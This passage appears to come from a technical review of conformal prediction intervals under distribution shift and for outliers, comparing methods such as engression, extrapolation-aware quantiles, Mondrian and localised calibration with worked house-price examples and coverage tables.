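The twelfth method, a weighted version of CQR, covered about 95% of the points for which it gave a finite interval. But it returned the whole number line for 85% of the hard-shift points on average, and for 98% on the five extrapolation data sets. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few points that got finite intervals.

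Lawal and colleagues found that exact weights gave infinite intervals as often as estimated ones, because too few calibration points had substantial weight. An infinite interval is at least appropriate when the calibration data contain nothing relevant. Finite intervals are more dangerous because the method cannot detect a change in the relation between features and response.

Widening restored coverage for Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Some of their intervals reached full coverage, but only by becoming twice as wide as the range of the response. The width depends on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly the model expects the response to vary. Choosing the kernel with the training data changed hard-shift coverage by as much as 47 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Across all the methods, improvements from tuning on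 the original distribution were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements under the hard shift. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly, but their intervals were too narrow.

### Assuming that slopes stay within the observed range

Where the training and test distributions do not overlap, finite intervals require an assumption about how the response behaves outside the training data. Pfister and Bühlmann apply the slope assumption behind their extrapolation score to the quantiles of the response. Their intervals run from the lowest value the assumption allows for the lower quantile to the highest value it allows for the upper quantile.

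Suppose the training data end at 500 square metres, where the lower and upper quantiles are $1.2 million and $1.6 million, and that both quantiles rise by $2,000 to $4,000 per square metre within the data. Assuming they keep rising at rates in that range, the interval at 600 square metres is $1.4 million to $2.0 million. At 1,000 square metres it is $2.2 million to $3.6 million, which is $1.4 million wide, compared with $400,000 at the edge of the data. If the assumption is true and the quantiles are known, coverage is at least the target at every input, even without a conformal step.

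Pfister and Bühlmann tested interval coverage on the tree and abalone data with an 80% target, using quantile forests and quantile neural networks, each with and without a CQR correction. On random splits, all the intervals covered about 80% of the test points. When the test block was a range of sizes missing from the training data, the standard intervals undercovered on some blocks, even with the CQR correction. The extrapolation-aware versions did not undercover and were slightly conservative.

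Sorting the points by extrapolation score showed the same pattern. The two kinds of interval had similar coverage at low scores, but at high scores coverage fell below 80% for the standard intervals and rose above 80% for the extrapolation-aware ones. At high scores on the abalone data, the standard forests and networks behaved quite differently from each other, while their extrapolation-aware versions behaved alike.

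Widening the intervals worked here, but the main text shows coverage only in plots and gives no average widths, so it is hard to judge how much wider the intervals became. Pfister and Bühlmann take the results as evidence that their assumption holds on these two data sets, though they say it can't be checked in general. The evidence is limited, because bounds that are too wide can maintain coverage even where the assumption fails.

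### Learning the curve from the noise

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) relies on a different assumption about where the noise enters. The usual model, Y = g(X) + η, adds noise to the response. *Engression* uses Y = g(X + η), which adds noise to the input before applying g.

For example, suppose that attics and clever layouts make some houses sell as if they were up to 50 square metres larger than they are. If the data end at 500 square metres, the best houses of that size sell for as much as a typical 550-square-metre house, so the spread of their prices shows how price depends on size up to 550. A method that fits only the average price doesn't use this information. Engression instead trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of responses at each input.

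Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g always rises or always falls, this recovers the median curve beyond the training data, up to a distance equal to the largest noise value. In their simulations, training inputs went up to 2 and the noise reached about 2. The estimated median stayed close to the true median for inputs up to about 4, then began to diverge.

They also built 95% intervals on three real data sets using engression, linear quantile regression, quantile forests and ordinary linear regression, and tested them outside the training range. Engression and most of the others covered about 95% of the training points, but only engression kept good coverage outside the range. In one data set, where the task was to predict global temperature from radiation, the relation is curved in the training data and straight beyond it, so the linear methods fitted the wrong slope.

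The gain came from predicting the quantiles better, not from widening the intervals to allow for ignorance. None of the methods had a conformal step, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about conformal intervals. The intervals also don't account for the uncertainty from a finite sample.

The assumption about the noise cannot be checked outside the training range, but there is some evidence that engression tolerates violations. Shen and Meinshausen compared point predictions in 590 settings, using pairs of variables in both directions, so the assumption had to fail in at least one direction unless the relation was linear. Averaged over tuning settings, engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 14% of the settings, compared with 60% to 64% for standard neural network regression. These results are for point predictions, and a method that predicts well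 on average can still have poor interval coverage.

### New families of molecules

Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, tested intervals for how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins. They split 350,400 measured protein-molecule pairs by scaffold, the molecule's core structure, so that test molecules had unfamiliar cores. Their model combines four small networks, called experts. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between the experts and aleatoric uncertainty from the noise they predict. Binding strength is on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold change.

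| Method (90% target, new scaffolds) | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16% | 0.37 |
| Expert disagreement, no calibration | 48% | 1.49 |
| Predicted noise, no calibration | 40% | 1.07 |
| Constant-width conformal | 91% | 3.97 |
| Conformal, scaled by disagreement | 91% | 4.03 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted noise | 91% | 4.76 |

Conformal calibration restored coverage, but at a width of about 4 units. Such an interval spans a factor of 10,000 in binding strength. Scaling it by uncertainty did not improve average coverage or shorten the intervals, although it did rank the errors better than a constant width can. (Another table in the paper gives widths of 4.62 and 4.05 for the two scaled versions, so it is unclear which is narrower.)

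The shift probably isn't the main reason Monte Carlo dropout covered only 16%. The uncalibrated intervals from expert disagreement covered only 52% on a random split, compared with 48% on new scaffolds. Badkul and Xie do not report dropout on the random split, but dropout, like disagreement, leaves out measurement noise, which would make its intervals too narrow even without a shift.

The conformal intervals did about equally well on both splits, with 90% coverage and widths of 3.7 to 4.3 on the random one. Badkul and Xie note that theory does not guarantee this, because the calibration and test molecules come from different chemical types. The calibration scaffolds may also have been new to the model, as they would be if each scaffold went into only one part of the data. This could explain the result, because the calibration errors would then already include the difficulty of predicting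 unfamiliar molecules. The intervals would work on the next batch of molecules only if it is about as unfamiliar as the calibration batch, which no one can check in advance.

Coverage also stayed near 90% for most individual scaffolds, including the 15 rarest with more than ten molecules. With so few molecules, however, the standard error for one scaffold is up to nine percentage points.

### Widening with distance

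Chen and Ferson widen their predictions as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data increases. They measure the model's errors on calibration points, fit polynomial upper and lower limits to the errors as a function of distance, and use the upper limit for any point beyond the edge of the training data. Their predictions are probability boxes, pairs of curves that bound the unknown distribution of the response.

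The method was trained on the central part of each data set and tested on the outer part. The table compares it with a network that predicts a mean and a noise level. Breadth is the area between the two curves divided by the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the response. For a plain interval, that area is the interval's length.

| Data set | Noise-only network: coverage on outer points | Chen and Ferson: coverage on outer points | Breadth, central points | Breadth, outer points |
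|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 46% | 100% | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Boston housing | 15% | 100% | 1.45 | 2.30 |
| Kin8nm | 86% | 100% | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Energy | 62% | 100% | 3.32 | 6.41 |
| Wine | 45% | 100% | 3.39 | 8.63 |
| Concrete | 62% | 100% | 2.49 | 13.02 |
| Power plant | 73% | 100% | 65.36 | 74.95 |
| Naval propulsion | 50% | 100% | 234.64 | 241.62 |

On the wine data, Chen and Ferson also report coverage by distance, which stays roughly constant while the breadth grows.

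The widening restores coverage, but most of the intervals are too wide to be useful. A fixed interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the response has a breadth of 1 and covers 90% of a data set without using any features. Only the yacht intervals are narrower than that on central points, where there is no shift, and no intervals are narrower on outer points.

The comparison also overstates the need for widening. A second baseline, a mixture of networks that includes epistemic uncertainty, already covered 89% to 100% of the outer points. The noise-only network covered just 26% of the central Boston points, so it was already failing on that dataset without any shift.

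We can't test the assumption that errors outside the range of the data stay below a polynomial fitted to errors inside it. Very wide prediction intervals make this assumption easier to satisfy, and 100% coverage on every data set suggests that the limits were much wider than necessary.

### When features and labels both shift

All of these methods assume some link between the old distribution and the new one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove what goes wrong without such an assumption. Their result is for classification methods that aim to cover each class at the target rate, using labelled data from the old distribution and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one.

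A simplified version of their argument uses a disease as an example. Half of the new patients are old and half are young, and their records contain no other information about the disease. In one possible world, 20% of the old patients and none of the young have it. In another, 20% of both groups have it. The unlabelled records are identical in the two worlds, so any method that uses only those records must return the same prediction sets in both.

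In the first world, a method can cover 90% of the cases by listing the disease for 90% of the old patients, or 45% of all patients. In the second, it must list the disease for at least 90% of all patients. A method that reaches 90% coverage in both worlds must therefore list the disease twice as often as the first world requires. More unlabelled records do not help, because they are the same in both worlds.

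By the theorem, any label-free method that covers every class in all such worlds must return needlessly large sets in some of them. Coverage without labels is still possible, since returning every class always covers. The theorem does not apply if the shift is known to affect only the features, or only how common each class is.

In experiments with a 90% coverage target, Han and colleagues compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class, both computed from the old data.

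| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs (65 classes) | 98% → 97% | 19% | 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Corrupted images (100 classes) | 84% → 82% | 39% | 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97% → 95% | 46% | 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| One action-recognition data set to another (5 classes) | 50% → 49% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

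Separate thresholds helped a great deal in the first row and not at all in the last. You can't tell in advance from the old thresholds alone whether separate ones will help. In the first row, the single threshold had 98% average coverage but missed four in five examples of one class.

The same argument applies to the farmhouses. Their floor areas and locations would be the same whether they sold for the price the city model predicts or a tenth of it, so only actual sales can show whether the model's predictions are accurate.

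Han and colleagues also work out how many labels from the new distribution are enough. Their procedure sets a threshold for each class so that all the thresholds hold at once with a chosen confidence. With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, it needs at least 74 labelled examples of every class before all the thresholds are finite. If the examples are unsorted and a class makes up one in a thousand of them, finding 74 of that class would require labelling about 74,000 examples.

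## Can any method guarantee coverage on outliers?

Guaranteeing coverage should be easier on mansions than on foreign farmhouses. A method can guarantee 90% coverage on average over a group of mansions that the user defines in advance, but guaranteeing 90% at each individual mansion requires assumptions about how prices behave.

### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that conditional coverage is out of reach if it has to hold for every data distribution. By Vovk's version, a method that achieves it must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result more simply. If inputs vary continuously, then

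P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every response y.

A 90% interval for a house's price must therefore contain one dollar at least 90% of the time, and the same holds for one billion dollars.

The proof compares two worlds that are almost impossible to distinguish from the data. Take 1,000 sales and a region of the feature space around the new house so small that only one sale in a million falls in it. The first world is the real city. The second is identical, except that every house in the region sells for one dollar. The data differ only if one of the 1,000 sales falls in the region, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. In the second world, conditional coverage requires the intervals in the region to include one dollar at least 90% of the time. Because the data are the same at least 99.9% of the time, the intervals in the region must also include one dollar at least 89.9% of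 the time in the first world. Shrinking the region brings this figure toward 90%, and the same argument works for any price.

This limit applies to ordinary houses too. A thousand sales of similar houses don't help, because an unrestricted distribution can change abruptly between any two of them. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same limit by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger class of distributions.

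If an exact input can recur, as with identical flats in one block, a method can guarantee coverage for it by calibrating on those flats alone. Assumptions about the data also help. Vovk notes that useful intervals with conditional coverage exist for linear models with normally distributed noise. The asymptotic theorems for EPICSCORE and CREDO rely on both assumptions and unlimited data. The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee than coverage at every input.

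### Coverage on every large group

Barber and colleagues study a compromise that requires 90% coverage on every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, including groups not specified in advance.

One way to get at least 1 − α coverage on every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of all points is to raise the marginal coverage target to 1 − αδ. If the intervals miss at most αδ of all points, then even a group that contains every miss has a miss rate of at most αδ/δ = α. For groups of at least 5% and a 90% target, this means a marginal target of 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5%.

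This makes the intervals much wider. If errors follow the same bell curve everywhere, the margin grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations for every house. In the earlier example, where 5% of points are outliers with errors three times as large, constant-width intervals need a margin of 4.93 instead of 1.77. Outliers then have 90% coverage, and typical points have almost 100%. The method also needs at least 199 calibration points, because with fewer the threshold is infinite.

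Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. For inputs that vary continuously, the average length must be at least that of the shortest possible intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage, minus a small saving that is sometimes available by returning an empty set at random. In the bell-curve case, I find no saving, so the bound corresponds exactly to the margin of 2.81.

The difficulty comes from allowing every possible group, including groups with no sensible description. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider restricted collections of groups, such as all balls in the feature space. They measure how rich a collection is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which it can pick out every possible subset. With d features, the collection of all balls has VC dimension d + 1. Useful intervals are possible if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), where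 n is the number of calibration points.

Their method for restricted collections computes a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new house and uses the largest. This can be hard to compute, and *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes the method as potentially far too conservative. It also helps little with isolated points. If a ball around a mansion is large enough to hold 5% of all houses, it will contain many ordinary houses, so good coverage on the ball does little to ensure good coverage for the mansion.

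### Groups chosen in advance

If the user can name the groups, the problem becomes much easier. Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration points into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate threshold for each. Nichols and colleagues did this by setting one threshold for each range of predicted shielding.

If a group's calibration and test points are exchangeable, the rank argument for the marginal guarantee and its coverage formula both apply within the group, using only that group's calibration points. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies this to groups of survey respondents. The smallest group has 32 calibration points, so its expected coverage at a 90% target is 30/33, or 90.9%.

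Vovk tested separate calibration for spam and ordinary email on 4,601 messages, with a target error rate of 5%. A single threshold gave error rates of 3.6% on ordinary email and 9.1% on spam. With a separate threshold for each type, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. The share of messages that received both labels rose slightly, from 0.4% to 1.2%.

Those two groups were large. For outliers, the main difficulty is getting enough data. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration outliers, because with eight the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9 and there is no ninth score. With few outliers, coverage also varies a lot from one calibration set to the next. The table uses Vovk's exact binomial formula and assumes 5% of points are outliers.

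| Calibration outliers | Calibration set that contains this many on average | Average outlier coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 180 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 72% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 83% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 85% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | 88% |

Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 points. In the CREDO benchmark, which uses 24% of the rows for calibration, seven of the twelve data sets are large enough for that. The Concrete data set would have about 12 calibration outliers, so the threshold would be their largest score.

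Coverage can still be uneven within a group, as Boruah found with quartiles. If a fifth of the outliers, or 1% of all houses, are castles, coverage on castles could be as low as 50%. Giving castles their own threshold would require calibration data on castles, and you would need about 900 calibration houses to expect even nine of them.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the group guarantee from coverage to other losses. This could matter for outliers, since the loss can be chosen to grow with how far the true value falls outside the interval. But the loss must have a known upper limit, and the largest loss in the calibration data cannot be used as that limit.

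### Calibrating outliers separately

To give outliers their own threshold, we need a rule that decides whether a house is an outlier. The rule can use the training data, as Vovk's theorem allows, but not the calibration responses. The labels from the CREDO benchmark won't do, because they come from a map of the whole test set. A nearest-neighbour rule works:

1. For each training house, find the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour among the other training houses. Let c be the 95th percentile of these distances.
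2. Call any other house an outlier if the distance to its 15th nearest training house is more than c.
3. Apply the rule to the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration houses, about 50 will be outliers.
4. With exactly 50, the outlier threshold is the 46th smallest of their scores. The threshold for the other 950 houses is the 856th smallest of theirs.
5. Label each new house by the same rule and use the matching threshold.

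The share of outliers need not be exactly 5%, and the guarantee holds even if the distance is a poor measure of rarity.

The table below uses the example where errors are three times as large on outliers, and assumes that the rule identifies the outliers exactly. The margins are for a large calibration set and are in standard deviations of the errors on typical points. The last column gives the lowest outlier coverage that each method's guarantee allows.

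| Intervals | Typical margin | Outlier margin | Outlier coverage | Guaranteed outlier coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, constant width | 1.77 | 1.77 | 45% | 0% |
| One threshold, 1.5 times as wide on outliers | 1.72 | 2.59 | 61% | 0% |
| One threshold, 3 times as wide on outliers | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90% | 0% |
| One threshold, constant width, 99.5% target | 4.93 | 4.93 | 90% | 90% |
| Separate thresholds | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90% | 90% |

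The third row and the last row contain the same intervals. In the third row they are right because the uncertainty estimate happened to be right, which the user can't know without checking coverage on outliers. In the last row, the calibration outliers determine the margin.

The two approaches work well together. If the score divides the error by an estimate that is 1.5 times as large on outliers, the separate outlier threshold rises to 3.29 and the margin is again 4.93. The uncertainty estimate then only has to determine which outliers get the longest intervals, because the threshold computed from the calibration outliers sets the average coverage across outliers.

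Separate thresholds also protect against a change in the mix of houses. If mansions go from 5% to 50% of sales and nothing else changes, average coverage stays at 90%. This protection doesn't extend to foreign farmhouses, because the rule would label most of them as outliers and give them the threshold for local mansions, which may be unrelated to their prices.

Coverage on true outliers depends on how well the rule identifies them. Suppose only half of the points it labels are true outliers, and it misses half of all true outliers. The outlier threshold would then be about 3.84. The intervals would cover 90% of the labelled group, including 80% of its true outliers and nearly all of its other points, but only about 43% of the unlabelled outliers. Coverage on all true outliers would be about 62%, which is better than 45% but far below the 90% target, even though the guarantee would still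 hold.

### Coverage over a class of reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues start from another way to write conditional coverage. Coverage is exactly 90% at almost every input if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.9)] = 0

for every function f of the features. Each f gives some houses more weight than others. With f = 1 everywhere, the equation describes marginal coverage, and with f = 1 for outliers and 0 for other houses, it describes outlier coverage. Requiring it for all functions is impossible, so Gibbs and colleagues require it for a class that the user chooses.

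Their method replaces the single threshold with a function of the features, g(x). The user picks d basis functions, such as a constant and the distance to the training data, and g is a weighted sum of them. For each candidate price y, the method adds the new house with that price to the calibration set, fits g by quantile regression on all n + 1 scores, and keeps y if its score is at most g(x). A shortcut avoids refitting for every price. If the constant is the only basis function, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

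The guarantee comes from minimizing the pinball loss. At the minimum, a small change to g in the direction of any f in the class leaves the total loss unchanged. For a 90% target, such a change alters the loss by 0.1·f(x) for each covered point and by −0.9·f(x) for each missed one, so the weighted share of misses must be 10%. The fit includes the new house in the same way as the calibration houses, so the same holds for it on average.

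For outliers, an obvious choice is a constant plus the distance to the 15th nearest training house. The intervals then have at least 90% coverage both on the population as it is and on one where each house's frequency is multiplied by its distance. A mansion at distance 5 would count five times as much as an ordinary house at distance 1, which would raise mansions from 5% to 21% of sales. Both guarantees are averages over all distances, so coverage could still be poor for the houses farthest from the training data if errors grow much faster than linearly with distance.

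The method allows groups to overlap, unlike Mondrian calibration. Coverage on each group G is at least 90%, and if the scores vary continuously it exceeds 90% by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

With 1,000 calibration points and two groups, one of which is the 5% of points that are outliers, coverage on the outliers is between 90% and 94%. With ten groups, the upper limit is no longer informative. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90% coverage on every group.

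In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, adding functions to the class made the intervals longer, even though none of the added features were related to the response. If the class has more dimensions than there are data points, the method returns the whole number line. The user also has to know which reweightings matter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists this limitation along with large prediction sets.

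For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the regression, which gives up exact coverage but lets them estimate how far coverage will be from the target. They tested this on data about violent crime in different communities, with 650 calibration points and a 90% target. Coverage was on target for reweightings by the communities' racial make-up, which they had put in the unpenalised part of the class. The estimates showed undercoverage for communities with older populations and overcoverage for those with high incomes. Estimated and actual coverage agreed closely at two points checked over 200 random splits. Such estimates would be a useful warning for outliers, but the neighbourhoods at those two points were broad, with an effective sample size of about 275 out of 694 test points.

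*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on both the features and the response. Its error bound has the group's share of the population in the denominator, so the bound for a 5% group is 20 times larger than it would be for the whole population. With 1,000 calibration points and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is about 1.7, which is uninformative because coverage errors cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take more than a million points. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out large ones.

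### Calibrating on nearby points

Localised conformal prediction doesn't use groups, and instead gives more weight to calibration points near the new point. Simply centring the weights on the new point can break even the marginal guarantee. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain that the resulting threshold is right for a typical point near the new one but may be wrong for the new point itself.

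They fix this by drawing a random location near the new house and centring the weights there. Given that location, the new house is like a draw from the original population, reweighted towards houses near the location. This is a covariate shift with known weights, so the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction applies, and marginal coverage is at least 90% for independent draws from any distribution.

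There is also a guarantee for any group B. If the method gives equal weight to all calibration points within a distance h of the random location, coverage on B is at least

1 − α − (share of points that are in B and within 2h of its edge) / (share of points in B).

With a 90% target, the guarantee drops to 70% if a fifth of the outliers lie that close to the border with ordinary houses. A smaller h reduces this loss but leaves fewer usable calibration points, and with fewer than nine the interval is infinite.

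Adding features makes this trade-off much worse. If the points are spread evenly in a ball of radius r and h is r/20, the guaranteed coverage is 80% with one feature but only 33% with eight, because most of an eight-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. With eight features, the ball would also have about 26 billion times the volume of the neighbourhood that supplies the calibration points.

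A mansion with only two similar ones in the calibration data will get either an infinite interval or one that depends mostly on ordinary houses. The infinite interval at least doesn't understate the uncertainty, and the method produces it without estimating that uncertainty. In Hore and Barber's one-feature simulations, with 2,000 calibration points, strongly localised intervals overcovered in the tails of the feature distribution, probably because so few points were there.

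In simulations with up to 50 features, Hore and Barber compared coverage on the inner and outer halves of the data. Except with very few features, their method's coverage was about one percentage point off the 90% target on each half, while an earlier localised method's was about three points off. Half of the data is a very large group, so their test on 4,177 abalones is more relevant. They sorted the animals by length and measured coverage in sliding windows that each held 5% of them. With the smallest neighbourhoods, their method's coverage stayed close to 90% across the whole range of lengths, while the earlier method's was well above 90% in some places and well below it in others.

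Because of the randomness, two runs on the same house can give different intervals. This is a practical drawback, since a seller who dislikes the first interval could ask for another.

### Calibrating on confidence and trust

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, look for a small number of variables that predict where a classifier's prediction sets will miss. They found that misses are most common where the classifier is confident and wrong. Its confidence is easy to read off, as the highest probability it gives to any class. Whether it is wrong is unknown at prediction time, so they use a trust score:

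trust(x) = (distance to the nearest training point of any other class) / (distance to the nearest training point of the predicted class).

The trust score is based on distances from an input to the training points of each class, leaving out the most isolated points. A high score means that the input sits among examples of the class the classifier chose. Kaur and colleagues use a class of reweightings based on confidence and trust to aim for the target coverage within ranges of both variables.

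Kaur and colleagues tested the method on two large collections of photographs and on a version of each in which some classes have very few images. Coverage gaps shrank on all four datasets. On photographs of skin conditions, coverage improved across skin types, although the method had no information about skin type. These gains are for classes and demographic groups, and the researchers describe the improvement as general rather than universal.

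The trust score is a ratio, so it does not measure how isolated a point is. An image at distances of 1.1 and 1 from the two nearest classes has a score of 1.1, and so does an image at distances of 11 and 10. The first is a borderline case and the second is far from every class, but the method treats them alike if the classifier is equally confident about both. A guarantee over ranges of trust and confidence can therefore hold while coverage on the isolated images is poor.

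Kaur and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Yuksekgonul and others that matches the outlier problem more closely. It estimates how atypical an input is from the density of the data around it and calibrates atypical inputs separately, as in the nearest-neighbour example above but with a different measure of rarity.
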